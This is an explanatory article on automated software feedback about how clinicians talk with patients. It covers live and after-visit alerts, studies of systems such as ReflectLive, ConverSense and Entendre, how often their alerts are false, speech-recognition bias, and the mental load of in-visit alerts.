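# Automated feedback on clinicians' communication: effects on workflow and diagnosis, and proposed safeguards

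## Automated feedback on how clinicians talk with patients

Automated communication feedback is information that software gives clinicians about how they talk and behave with patients, such as how long each person spoke, who interrupted whom, whether the clinician asked open questions, and whether the clinician responded to worries the patient voiced. The software analyzes a recording of the visit, usually audio and sometimes video. Researchers built the first systems in the 2010s, mostly for teaching. By 2026, several companies sold or had announced versions that use the recordings many doctors already make to write their notes.

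The following visit is invented but ordinary. A 58-year-old man sees his family physician about a burning feeling in his chest. With his permission, she records the visit on her phone. A few seconds into his account, she interrupts to ask whether the pain spreads to his arm, and he says it doesn't. Some minutes later, he mentions that his brother died of a heart attack in the spring. She nods while typing and moves on to the tests she wants to order. She explains the plan clearly enough but never asks him to repeat it in his own words, a check that clinicians call teach-back.

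Recording visits is now routine. The phone runs an *ambient scribe*, software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note. According to KFF Health News, the patient usually gives verbal permission, and the scribe then filters out the small talk and arranges the conversation under the headings of a note. But in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), a patient who had agreed to a scribe admitted to feeling "a little freaked out" in hindsight.

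Communication feedback also uses the recording of the visit. Software separates the two voices, transcribes the speech, then counts and classifies features of the conversation. For this visit, it might report that the physician spoke for two thirds of the time, interrupted the patient's opening account, did not respond when he mentioned his brother's death, and ended without teach-back.

### When the clinician finds out

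With a *live alert*, the physician learns of the interruption while the patient is still in the room, so she can still stop and let him finish. The alert may appear on a screen, sound in an earpiece or buzz on the wrist. Some live alerts force a response, such as a window that stays open until she clicks it away. Others are passive displays, such as a small bar at the edge of the screen that changes colour as her share of the talking grows. She can ignore a passive display, though she may still glance at it. Vendors of other live software use this difference as a selling point. Abridge, a scribe company, advertises "real-time intelligence without the interruption" for the clinical information it shows during visits.

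*After-visit feedback* reaches the clinician once the patient has gone, usually as a summary or a dashboard. It cannot distract her during the visit, but it can help that patient only if she calls him back.

In the third setting, clinicians or students practise on a simulated patient, so no patient can be harmed, and receive feedback. The simulated patient is played by an actor or, increasingly, by software. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation for Teaching Consultation Skills* compared actors with SimConverse, a platform that holds a spoken conversation, immediately grades it against a fixed rubric and lets the learner try again. Some practice systems give feedback during the conversation, such as the chatbot for mental health professionals in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*.

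Results from practice with simulated patients are mixed. In an earlier randomized trial, a University of Rochester team showed that its simulated patient, SOPHIE, improved the way clinicians talk about serious illness. The team's *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) extended the system to 24 scenarios and added an automated assessor whose scores agreed with human ratings about as well as individual human raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.76). Of 59 clinicians and students who tried it, 92% found it engaging and 83% found it clinically relevant, but these ratings don't measure how participants later spoke to patients. A year-long randomized trial, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, found that students who used an AI patient did not improve their skills significantly more than the control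 group. The investigators suspected that their simulator gave too few emotional cues for students to respond to.

### Talk about the conversation, advice about the illness

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice on diagnosis or treatment. For the man with the burning chest, it might list reflux and angina as possible causes, or remind the physician to order an electrocardiogram because of his family history. Communication feedback would instead address how she talks with him, for example by pointing out that she interrupted him.

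The definitions clearly separate feedback on communication from diagnostic advice, but products often combine them. Speak AI's *AI prompts for doctors* provides ready-made instructions that doctors can run on a visit transcript. One rates how clearly the doctor explained the diagnosis. Another lists every symptom the patient mentioned and flags those the doctor has not yet followed up, which comes close to diagnostic advice. risr/'s *AI Clinical Coach*, a practice tool, scores learners' communication and clinical reasoning together.

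### Why anyone wants it

The chatbot evaluation notes that communication takes up to half of a physician's working time, yet medical curricula sometimes give it little room. After training, feedback mostly stops. Harsini, Tofighi and colleagues (2022) write in *An Evolution of Reporting*, a radiology review, that communication skills often stay basic and decline once school is over. Butow and Hoque (2020), in *Using artificial intelligence to analyse and teach communication in healthcare*, write that skills clinicians learn in a course may not carry over into practice, and that auditing them over the long term is hard. A trained person can label a recording utterance by utterance, but the work is slow and costly, and few clinics pay for it.

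Patients rate their doctors through satisfaction surveys, which go out after the visit and ask for an overall impression. The scores usually come back pooled over many visits, so a physician who reads in the autumn that her patients feel unheard cannot connect that to interrupting a man in May as he described his chest symptoms. Vendors of automated feedback use this weakness of surveys to market their products.

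Ryan, Luz and colleagues set out the idea early and clearly in *Using artificial intelligence to assess clinicians' communication skills*, published in the *BMJ* on 18 January 2019. They noted that few doctors ever have their communication with patients formally evaluated, and that most cannot tell whether they communicate better or worse than their colleagues. The senior author was Glyn Elwyn of Dartmouth. According to Dartmouth's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Doctors and Patients Have Better Conversations?*, the team wanted to analyse the words, turn-taking and tone of recorded visits. Analysis of words could show whether doctor and patient understood each other and whether the doctor used jargon. Analysis of turn-taking could show who was speaking and whether the doctor paused long enough for a question. Analysis of tone would follow the example of aviation, where algorithms had assessed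 pilots' communication from the pitch and energy of their voices.

Elwyn and his co-authors also expected that software would eventually prompt doctors in real time to consider diagnoses they might miss, and that turn-taking analysis might "intervene to prevent kneejerk decisions to order invasive investigations". In their example, a doctor mistakes a patient's heartburn for heart pain because nobody asked enough questions. They also thought a patient's voice might reveal depression or early heart failure. The first prominent proposal for communication feedback therefore combined it with clinical decision support and treated a change in diagnosis as one of the benefits. Elwyn and his co-authors conceded that the AI of the day could not follow how a skilled clinician adapts to each patient.

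### From sensing prototypes to language models

Prototypes in the 2010s relied on software that detected specific behaviours. *EQClinic* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2016) described a video platform on which medical students interviewed simulated patients while software detected their nonverbal behaviour, which otherwise took a tutor hours to annotate by hand. ReflectLive used similar detection in live video consultations, and ConverSense later inferred *social signals*, qualities of an interaction such as warmth or dominance, from recorded primary care visits. Designers of these systems had to choose in advance which behaviours to detect and build a detector for each.

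A large language model can judge many behaviours in one pass, given only a transcript and a written rubric. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied one system to several of the schemes researchers use to label clinical talk. Models can also write the feedback. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), mental health experts rated generated feedback on therapy sessions highly, with one version scoring 4.40 out of 5 for clarity. When asked to choose between two versions, one of which drew on retrieved reference material, the experts did not reliably agree on which was better. Readable feedback is now easy to produce, but what counts as good feedback on a given conversation remains partly a matter of taste, even among clinicians. The ratings also don't show whether therapists who read the feedback would run their next session differently.

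Tools that work from transcripts lack the visual information that older prototypes had. Harsini and colleagues point out that software that analyzes only the audio of a visit may miss much of the exchange, because people communicate so much through facial expressions.

### Why scribes make it cheap

The main obstacles to giving clinicians feedback on their communication used to be recording the visit, getting the patient's consent and transcribing the conversation. A clinic with an ambient scribe already does all three. Dictation software didn't remove these obstacles, because the clinician dictated alone. As *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains, a scribe captures the conversation itself and processes it in several stages into a draft that the clinician reviews. Abridge projected that it alone would support more than 80 million conversations in 2026, across 250 large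 health systems. Adoption has outpaced evaluation, and PHTI, a nonprofit institute that assesses health technology, published the lessons of early adopters in *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) rather than wait for formal assessments.

Analyzing the transcript now costs very little. Five biomedical engineering undergraduates at Arizona State University, working with Mayo Clinic physicians, built a coaching tool for recorded visits from ready-made speech models, including one that identifies who is speaking when. *Clinical Communication Platform*, by Don, Hochberg and colleagues, presents the tool as a replacement for training with actors. *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, a randomized trial at Yale, split 13 instructors in a workshop on interviewing patients into two groups. One group used a scribe to record their spoken comments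 to first-year students, and a language model turned the transcripts into written feedback. The other group wrote feedback without AI. The AI-assisted notes were of higher quality, but the instructors still had to check them because, of 117 pieces of AI-written feedback, 8 mischaracterized what had happened and 2 were made up.

Scribes are imperfect tools for giving feedback on communication. The review of scribe technology cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error, and it lists wrongly attributed speech among the known faults. A note may still be usable if the speakers are swapped, but a count of interruptions may not be, since the patient's interruption is counted as the doctor's. Clinicians also talk differently when they use a scribe. The 17 family physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* described or showed a kind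 of speech meant for both the patient and the software. Feedback based on the physician's share of the talking would penalize her for those sentences, though she spoke them partly for the record.

### What companies offered in 2025 and 2026

Eleos Health makes a scribe for therapists and other behavioural health staff that reports a talk-versus-listen ratio from recorded sessions. The company claims that its session feedback raises the use of evidence-based techniques by 32%. VetRec, a scribe for veterinarians, generates a coaching report from the transcript of a visit, with metrics and comments on each phase of the visit. Only the clinician can see the report.

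Inflect's *Private coaching for the parts of medicine patients remember most* describes the most far-reaching feedback, with after-visit reviews that flag interruptions of the patient's opening story, missing teach-back, too few open questions early on and moments when the tone turns hesitant. The company calls these "diagnostic risk flags", reasoning that a patient the doctor interrupts may never mention the symptom that matters. It promises clinicians privacy, and also offers health systems' quality and safety teams aggregate signals from the same recordings. Inflect names no customers, so its product may be closer to a prototype than to something in use.

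Patient survey companies are also entering this field. In February 2025 Press Ganey, which measures patient experience for hospitals, announced that it would analyse the content and tone of visits recorded by Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, alongside its survey data. NRC Health, which does similar work, uses ambient listening when hospital leaders talk with patients on rounds, to find opportunities to coach staff.

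Most of this feedback comes after the visit. Press Ganey promised "real-time" coaching but did not specify whether that meant with the patient present. Companies that prompt clinicians during the visit mostly do so for purposes other than feedback on communication. Abridge's platform suggests topics to discuss, based on the patient's history and the conversation so far, and includes clinical decision support, as TechTarget reported in June 2026. DeepScribe prompts the clinician when the conversation has not yet met the requirements for a billing code. Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale* describes partner applications, including a diagnosis tool, that run inside Dragon Copilot, the product that has absorbed DAX Copilot. Live feedback on a physician's manner would therefore appear on a screen that already shows advice on topics, diagnoses and billing.

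### The two feared harms

Critics and designers worry first that feedback will disrupt clinicians' work. An alert in the room may draw the physician's attention away from the man with the burning chest just as he mentions his brother. It adds to her *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The Yale instructors reported a high load on this questionnaire whether or not they had the AI's help. Repeated alerts can also cause *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore alerts, including important ones, after receiving too many. A physician who gets used to dismissing alerts about how much she talks could dismiss a warning about a drug allergy too.

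The other fear is that feedback on the conversation will alter the diagnosis, though it might improve it. If the software prompts the physician to let her patient go on, she may hear that the burning comes after meals and when he lies down. But the software may also misclassify her necessary questions as domineering, and she may stop asking about his arm. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes this more likely. If clinical decision support suggested a wrong diagnosis, she could at least check it against the patient in front of her. A wrong judgment of her manner would affect the diagnosis indirectly, through the questions she no longer asked.

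## How a system turns a conversation into an alert, and how often it is wrong

To produce a live alert, software records the visit, identifies who is speaking, and measures features such as talk time, overlapping speech and pitch. Some systems then infer a social signal, such as warmth, from those features. The software compares the result with a threshold and sends an alert if the result crosses it. After-visit feedback follows the same steps but ends in a report. Errors in the early steps carry through to the alert or report.

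### Recording, separating, measuring

A system can measure talk time, pauses, overlaps and pitch from sound alone, but it needs a camera to measure gaze and posture. *ConverSense*, the feedback dashboard for primary care, uses only sound because Bedmutha, Tsedenbal and colleagues (2024) reasoned that microphones are easier to place in a clinic than cameras and bother people less. In *CommSense*, Wang, Hassan and colleagues (2024) recorded conversations with a smartwatch on the clinician's wrist.

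On a video call, each person's voice arrives separately, so the software can identify who is talking. In an exam room, one device picks up both voices, and a model must work out who spoke when, a step called diarization. Once each turn has a speaker, a start and an end, most measurements take only arithmetic. Talk time is the total length of a person's turns, a pause is the gap between one turn and the next, and an overlap is any time both people speak at once. Systems that analyze the words also need speech recognition to produce a transcript.

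The designers choose the thresholds. Wang and colleagues took theirs from guidance on talking with seriously ill patients and tuned some by hand. CommSense flags a clinician who speaks for more than half of the conversation, counts a ten-second silence after bad news as good practice, and marks down sentences of more than 15 words.

### Fixed rules: ReflectLive

Faucett, Lee and Carter (2017), in *I Should Listen More*, describe the rules used by ReflectLive, a system that gives clinicians live feedback during video consultations. The software counts an interruption when the clinician starts to speak while the patient is still speaking. It ignores overlaps shorter than 1.5 seconds, because people often say "mhmmm" or "I see" without wanting to take a turn speaking. During a longer overlap, the clinician's own thumbnail picture turns red and a counter goes up by one.

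The software estimates whether the clinician is looking past the left or right edge of a 27-inch monitor, and after two seconds it flashes a red bar on that side of the screen. A smaller indicator changes when the clinician's face drifts into the outer 15% of the picture on either side. Talk time has no threshold, so the clinician decides whether the balance is wrong. Two circles grow and shrink with the amount each person has spoken in the last 60 seconds, and older circles below them show up to five minutes of history.

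ReflectLive measures an overlap until either person stops talking, so whether the 1.5-second rule counts an interruption depends partly on how the patient reacts. Suppose a physician cuts in to ask whether a patient's pain spreads to his arm. If he falls silent within half a second, the software records nothing. If he talks over her for two seconds to finish his sentence, it records an interruption. The rule therefore misses interruptions of the patients who give way most easily, and they may be the ones who most need the physician to wait.

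Faucett and colleagues report no comparison of these counts with human coders. They made one check, after a clinician who tried the system complained that the gaze bar was inaccurate and fired too often. They reviewed the video and found that the warning had worked correctly, and the actor playing the patient also reported that the clinician had not made eye contact. A user's sense that an alert is false is therefore weak evidence by itself.

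### Learned signals: ConverSense

A rule as simple as the one for overlap can't detect warmth, so Bedmutha and colleagues trained models on human judgments. They cut 103 recorded primary care visits by ten clinicians into 531 three-minute slices. Trained coders rated each slice from 1 to 6, with 3 as neutral, on social signals drawn from the Roter Interaction Analysis System, a standard scheme for coding medical conversations. The coders agreed on 80.7% of the labels at first and settled the rest by discussion.

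For each slice, the software computes 26 features that describe turns, pauses and interruptions, and 152 that describe the sound of the voices, including pitch and loudness. It counts every overlap as an interruption, however short. Separate models then predict four signals for each speaker: dominance, interactivity (how involved the person is in the conversation), engagement (how receptive and responsive the person is) and warmth.

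The coders rated almost no slices as low, and only four showed a clinician of below-average warmth. Bedmutha and colleagues dropped the low-rated slices and trained the models to separate neutral from high. ConverSense can therefore distinguish an ordinary clinician from a notably warm one, but it has no basis for alerting anyone to a cold one.

Bedmutha and colleagues repeatedly trained the models on nine clinicians and tested them on the tenth. The table shows the results for clinicians' signals beside the score, calculated here from the published counts, that a program would get by always choosing the more common rating. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the model finds each of the two ratings, so a model that misses the rarer one scores badly.

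| Clinician's signal | Model accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the commoner rating | Model F1 | F1 of always choosing the commoner rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 72% | 69% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Interactivity | 66% | 76% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Engagement | 95% | 95% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Warmth | 58% | 67% | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The models learned something, since they scored higher than a constant answer on F1, the measure Bedmutha and colleagues chose to optimize. But an accuracy of 95% for engagement means little when 95% of slices have the same label. Warmth, probably the signal clinicians would most like to know about, was the hardest of the four to predict.

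A small laboratory study gave much better figures. Five physicians each saw two actors playing patients, and coders rated the ten recordings. Average accuracy per visit was 94% for dominance, 77% for interactivity, 89% for engagement and 95% for warmth. Scripted 15-minute visits may vary less than real ones, which could explain the difference. Ten visits are too few to show which set of figures a clinic should expect.

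The physicians were not convinced either. They rated their trust in the model at 5.2 out of 10 on average, and one thought her score of 2.8 was too low "given the number of concessions" she had made. Scores like 2.8 suggest more precision than the models have, because the dashboard shows neutral as 3 and high as 5 and averages these either-or predictions over the visit.

ConverSense takes about six minutes to process a 15-minute visit on a modest computer. Its designers intended it to give feedback after visits because clinicians in earlier research had found live feedback disruptive. *Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient-provider communication* (2024) applied the approach to feedback for primary care clinicians.

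### Judging the words

*Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses transcripts, not tone of voice. The researchers used speech recognition to transcribe recordings of 782 primary care visits made between 2002 and 2006. They then further trained BERT, an older type of language model, to classify each three-minute segment as above or below average on each of 17 signals. They reported an average accuracy of 90.1% across the signals.

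That figure covers only the 91 visits that human coders rated, in 512 segments. The other 691 visits have no human ratings to compare with the classifier's output. For seven signals, fewer than one segment in ten was rated high, so a program that always answered "low" would have been right more than 90% of the time on those signals. A better measure is how often the classifier ranks a high segment above a low one. It did so about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That makes it useful for comparing hundreds of visits but a poor basis for interrupting one physician.

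The speech recognizer got between 43% and 55% of words wrong, depending on the version, though these figures are overstated because the human transcripts used for comparison had identifying details removed. The classifier did better on the machine transcripts than on the human ones, and best on the less accurate of the two machine versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that recognition errors may carry information, as researchers have found in speech from people with dementia. Chance could also explain the result, because there were so few segments and the labels were so rare.

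Newer systems do not need this training. In *SocialLM*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave clinical transcripts to large language models from three families and prompted them in several styles to track 20 social behaviours. The models detected the behaviours reliably, but their performance varied with the patient's race and the part of the visit. To reduce this variation, the researchers combined the answers of several models, weighting them by patterns of agreement within groups. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works with commercial models that users can only query.

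In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, the Rochester team's automated assessor, which runs on GPT-5.4, performed about as well as individual human raters overall, although it saw only transcripts and some of the raters had watched the recordings. It did much worse on one of the three skills it scored, being explicit with the patient, where its correlation with the human average was 0.43. The team doesn't know why, and letting the model reason for longer did not help.

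*Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* shows a similar split. Two people and an AI coder labelled conversations in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons to change. The AI agreed well with the people on common, easily recognized acts such as giving information or asking an open question. It found no complex reflections, which are statements that add meaning to what the person has just said. The two people agreed only moderately on complex reflections and barely agreed on simple ones (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance). If trained coders can't agree on whether a clinician reflected a patient's feeling, nobody can say with confidence whether an alert about it was right.

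### When the measurement is right and the alert is wrong

A *false alert* reports a behaviour that did not occur or was appropriate. Agreement with coders shows only whether the behaviour occurred, so software that measures behaviour perfectly can still produce false alerts by flagging appropriate behaviour.

CommSense limits clinicians to half of the talk time, which would flag the average visit. *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* puts the ratio of physician to patient talk in real consultations at about 1.13 to 1.45, so the physician speaks for 53% to 59% of the time. All ten clinicians who tried ReflectLive spoke more than the patient in both of their consultations.

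The balance of talking also shifts within a visit. Several of those clinicians said they talk more near the end because that is when they explain the plan. One wanted to hear mostly from the patient early on and expected to talk more later. If a 60-second window turned red while the physician explained an electrocardiogram to the man with the burning chest, the system would have measured her share of the talking correctly but wrongly flagged her behaviour as a problem.

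Interruptions also need careful interpretation. A physician with 15 minutes must sometimes interrupt to get the history she needs, such as whether chest pain spreads to the arm, which she can't safely leave for later. A psychiatric clinician in the ReflectLive study said she may need to interrupt a patient to stop a run of negative self-talk. Others blamed slow internet connections, which can make two people talk over each other by accident. A cardiologist worried that his focused, task-oriented style would score badly, though he considered it effective.

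Faucett and colleagues suggested adjusting the software to the phase of the visit, so that it gives interruptions more weight in the opening minutes and lets the clinician talk more at the end. This would remove some false alerts, but the software would have to recognize the phases, which adds another step that can fail. With this change alone, the software would still flag the question about the arm, because the physician asks it near the start.

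### Accent, language and race

Speech recognition is more accurate for some speakers than for others, and this affects any system that reads its transcripts. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) tested eight speech recognition systems on 162 real interviews from an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital, in Kannada, Hindi and Indian English. Staff recorded the interviews on ordinary phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms. Some systems did well on Indian English but failed on local languages or on speech that mixed languages. Accuracy also differed between clinicians and patients, and between men and women.

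Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier findings. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that major commercial systems made nearly twice as many errors on the speech of African Americans as on that of white speakers. In German clinical interviews, Just and colleagues (2025) found more errors for people born outside Germany. Russell and colleagues (2024) found especially high error rates on short responses such as "Mmm" and "Okay". Clinicians use these responses to show that they are listening, so a transcript that drops them can make a clinician look unresponsive.

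Software that measures each person's share of the conversation by counting words will overstate the clinician's share if it misses a larger proportion of the patient's words. The clinician would then get more alerts about dominating the conversation with the patients whose speech the software recognizes worst. Systems that measure speaking time from the audio, as ReflectLive does, avoid this error.

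Chen and colleagues checked their classifier for racial differences and concluded that it was fair. Neither word error rates nor the rate at which the classifier labelled segments high differed significantly between white and non-white patients. But they compared word errors for only 75 white and 16 non-white patients, too few to rule out a sizeable gap. For the clinician's attentiveness, the plausible range ran from 35 percentage points fewer high labels for white patients to 9 points more. Equal rates of high labels would also show fairness only if clinicians treated both groups alike, which the project was meant to test. *SocialLM* later reported that performance varies with race, which is a reason to doubt that the problem is solved.

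### How many alerts in a visit are false

Even a good detector produces many false alerts when real lapses are rare. In a hypothetical example, a 15-minute visit is divided into thirty 30-second windows, and the physician has a real lapse in three of them. The software has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it gives an alert in 90% of windows with a lapse, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it gives no alert in 90% of windows without one.

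The three real lapses produce 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 alerts on average. The 27 other windows also produce 27 × 0.1 = 2.7, all of them false. The physician therefore gets about 5.4 alerts, half of them false. If specificity rises from 90% to 95%, the false alerts drop to 1.35 and the total to about four, of which a third are false.

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how common lapses are, as the next table shows for a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

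| Real lapses in the visit | Alerts at 90% specificity | Share false | Alerts at 95% specificity | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 76% | 2.4 | 62% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 50% | 4.1 | 33% |
| 6 | 7.8 | 31% | 6.6 | 18% |

Alerts become less reliable as a clinician's communication improves. If a physician improved from six lapses to one, her alerts would change from mostly right to mostly wrong, even with the same software.

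In a test of CommSense, 40 participants, 35 of them students, read scripted conversations aloud, some of which contained deliberate mistakes. For handling emotion, 28% of the segments that the software flagged as bad were false alerts, and it missed 32% of the bad segments. The corresponding figures were 16% and 44% for presence, which covers interruptions, and 34% and 19% for clarity. The result for presence looks worse than it was because more than half the participants failed to act out the scripted interruptions. Because the scripts were full of mistakes, the same software would produce a larger share of false alerts in an ordinary visit with fewer lapses.

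Products that monitor several behaviours at once produce more false alerts. Four detectors, each with 90% specificity, will fire about 12 times during a visit in which the physician does nothing wrong. Designers can set the thresholds higher, but then the software misses more lapses. With specificity raised to 99% and sensitivity reduced to 60%, the visit with three lapses would produce about two alerts on average, 13% of them false, and the software would miss an average of 1.2 lapses.

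## What an alert during the visit does to the clinician's attention

A correct alert takes up a clinician's attention just as a false one does. Suppose the physician's watch buzzes because she interrupted the man with the burning chest to ask about his arm. She has to notice the buzz, recognize that it isn't a text message, work out which moment it refers to, and decide whether her question was justified. If she accepts the criticism, she has to stop talking, invite him to go on, and pick up his story again, including anything he said while she was thinking about the alert.

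After the buzz stops, she also has to monitor her own talking while she listens to him and thinks about the causes of chest pain. Faucett and colleagues, who built ReflectLive, cite earlier research in which people found it hard to attend to a task and to feedback about themselves at the same time. They add that clinicians who can't improve their scores may find it unpleasant to focus on themselves and put less effort into rapport.

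How much a clinician loses by glancing at an alert depends on what she would otherwise have seen. Clinicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reported that with a scribe they looked at patients more and noticed things they might have missed, such as rapid breathing or a patient guarding part of the body. An alert on a screen or a watch takes away some of the time spent looking at the patient, but an alert that tells a physician she has been staring at her notes may add more of that time than it takes.

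The patient may also notice the alert. A doctor who checks her watch while a patient talks about his dead brother seems to be in a hurry, even if the alert was a reminder to slow down.

### Entendre: a display with a hidden operator

In *Visual Feedback on Nonverbal Communication*, Patel, Hartzler and colleagues tested a live feedback prototype called Entendre in 2013. Its software could not yet detect behaviour in real time, so a researcher watched each conversation over a video link and adjusted the display by hand. The participants believed a computer was doing this. They were 16 health professionals, mostly emergency medical technicians and nurses, and only one was a physician. Each counselled an actor playing a shy young woman for 10 to 12 minutes.

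The display had a small blue moon that grew into a large yellow sun as the professional showed more warmth, and a seesaw that tipped towards whoever was dominating the conversation. The researcher changed the display every 6.5 seconds on average.

Afterwards, the participants gave the display average ratings of 3.0 out of 5 for distraction and 3.3 for helpfulness, but they disagreed strongly. Eight thought the feedback improved their manner with the actor, three thought it worsened their manner, and five saw little effect. Half of the participants had the screen on the table, two feet to one side, and three of those eight said it drew their attention away from the actor. The other half had the screen behind the actor, closer to their line of sight, and were more likely to call it small and hard to see.

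The seesaw also changed what people said. One participant felt he should stop talking when it tipped towards him, even if he had not finished his topic. In a real visit, that could cut short an explanation of how to take a drug. A dentist found it hard to keep track of two moving pictures at once.

Patel and colleagues suspected that the frequent changes caused the distraction, so they designed a slower display, a lotus flower that gained a pair of petals every minute. Seven of the participants came back and watched it beside a recording of their own conversation. The first three found one update a minute too slow, because by the time the flower changed they could no longer remember what they had been saying. The researchers went back to continuous updates for the other four, and three of them found these informative. But all seven judged the flower while watching a recording, without having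 to listen to someone in front of them, so we can learn little about distraction from their approval. *Real-time Feedback on Nonverbal Clinical Communication* (Hartzler, Patel and colleagues, 2014) later described the theory behind the design and how clinicians received it.

### ReflectLive: ten clinicians, two visits each

Faucett and colleagues drew on Entendre's approach but used working software. They recruited nine physicians and a clinical psychologist, and six of the ten already saw patients by video. Each clinician held two video visits with the same actor, who played a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder and either irritable bowel syndrome or migraines. The clinicians took notes in their usual way. They had up to 15 minutes to interview the patient and make a plan, and took nine minutes on average.

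In one visit, the software measured the clinician's behaviour but hid the feedback. The researchers then explained the measurements, checked that the clinician understood them, and showed the feedback during the other visit. We calculated the averages and totals below from the published figures for each clinician.

| Measure | Feedback hidden | Feedback shown | Clinicians who improved | Clinicians who got worse |
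|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with gaze centred on the screen (average) | 85% | 88% | 7 | 1 |
| Clinician's share of the talking (average) | 65% | 63% | 7 | 3 |
| Interruptions by the clinician (total) | 38 | 19 | 6 | 3 |

Only the change in gaze was statistically significant (p = 0.035). Faucett and colleagues used a sign test, which counts how many people went up or down and ignores by how much. Two clinicians looked at the screen 100% of the time in both visits, and seven of the other eight improved. If the feedback had no effect, at least seven of eight would still improve about 3.5% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided declines, doubles this to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

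Three of the seven gains were smaller than one percentage point, because those clinicians already looked at the screen almost constantly. Most of the improvement came from a psychologist who went from 30% to 60% and a psychiatrist who went from 58% to 70%. Looking at the screen is an imperfect sign of attention. Another psychiatrist deliberately looked into the camera so that the patient would feel looked at, and the software counted this as centred. The actor playing the patient praised her eye contact, but she could not study the patient's face while looking into the camera.

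Three clinicians accounted for almost all of the fall in interruptions, going from 21 to one, while the other seven went from 17 to 18. The three explained that they had waited longer before speaking. Yet all ten said they paid little attention to the interruption counter, and most did not notice their interruptions as they happened. The three may have improved because they knew the software was counting, in which case a short briefing before the visit might have worked as well as an alert.

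The study's design can't separate those explanations, because the visit without feedback always came first and the briefing came between the two visits. Practice with the actor could also explain some of the change. Faucett and colleagues argue that practising clinicians needed little warming up, and that if the feedback visit had come first, the clinicians would have carried their new intentions into the other visit. A comparison group that received the briefing but no live display would have shown how much the display added.

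A urologist's results suggest that focusing on one behaviour can worsen another. He decided that listening mattered more than eye contact, and tried to give the patient more time and interrupt less. His share of the talking fell by ten percentage points, the largest drop of anyone. But he looked at his notes much more, so his centred gaze fell from 80% to 52%. He also interrupted three times instead of once.

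Some clinicians could not control their communication measures on their own. The three whose share of the talking rose had trouble getting the patient to say more. A psychiatrist found the patient's answers terse and asked more follow-up questions, and a cardiologist made more small talk to build rapport. Faucett and colleagues concluded that immediate feedback suits behaviours a clinician controls alone, such as gaze, and that patterns across several visits are a better guide to talk time and interruptions.

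### What the ten said about distraction

When they first saw the feedback demonstrated, all ten clinicians expected it to distract them. After the visit, nine said it had not. An internist said it did not interfere with asking questions or giving information. The exception was the psychologist, who objected to the flashing gaze bar but grew used to the rest of the display.

One of the nine, a psychiatrist, said that the display itself did not distract him but made him aware of his behaviour. He then found it "difficult to do two things at once", attending to the patient while wondering whether he was talking too much or interrupting. He thought that he would get used to it. People can say that a display does not distract them and still find the self-monitoring hard, so a single question about distraction will miss part of the burden.

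Faucett and colleagues observed that the four clinicians new to video visits concentrated on gathering medical information and had less attention left for adjusting their behaviour. Experience might well matter, but the psychologist with the largest gain in eye contact was also new to video visits. Three of the four also came from specialties with a more task-oriented style, which could explain the difference just as well.

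The results tables cover gaze, talk time and interruptions, but not mental effort, diagnostic accuracy or the actor's opinion of each visit. In both visits the clinician had to work out what was wrong, so the researchers could have checked whether the clinician missed more symptoms with the display on.

### Measuring the effort

Rego and Montague (2023), in *The Impact of Feedback Modalities and the Influence of Cognitive Load*, measured mental effort in 18 university students rather than clinicians. The students conducted mock job interviews over Zoom, with a researcher playing the candidate. Only five had interviewed anyone before.

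In one round, the student's phone or smartwatch vibrated. A steady buzz meant to pause and ask a question, and quick pulses meant to slow down and speak clearly. In another, coloured instructions appeared on the screen, with red for pausing, yellow for slowing down and green for doing well. In the third, the student got no signals while talking and read a written summary with ratings afterwards. The students filled in the NASA Task Load Index after each round.

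The 18 students reported the lowest load in the round with the summary. The average ratings, calculated from the published group figures, were 6.4 for vibration, 4.3 for colours and 2.7 for the summary. Fifteen students found the summary round less demanding than the vibration round (P=.001), and 16 found it less demanding than the colour round (P=.003). The ratings differed clearly on mental demand and time pressure but not on effort or frustration.

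These results overstate the case for summaries. Rego and Montague write that they varied the order to prevent bias, but the procedure they describe has vibration first, colours next and the summary last. If everyone followed that order, the students had the most practice by the summary round. The tasks also differed, since the students explored the candidate's background in the vibration round, described the company in the colour round and gave closing instructions in the summary round. And because nothing interrupted them in the summary round, the study compared talking with alerts to talking without any, which would be expected to feel easier. A clinician with a patient would also have far more to keep in mind than a student with a script, so the difference could be larger or smaller in a real visit.

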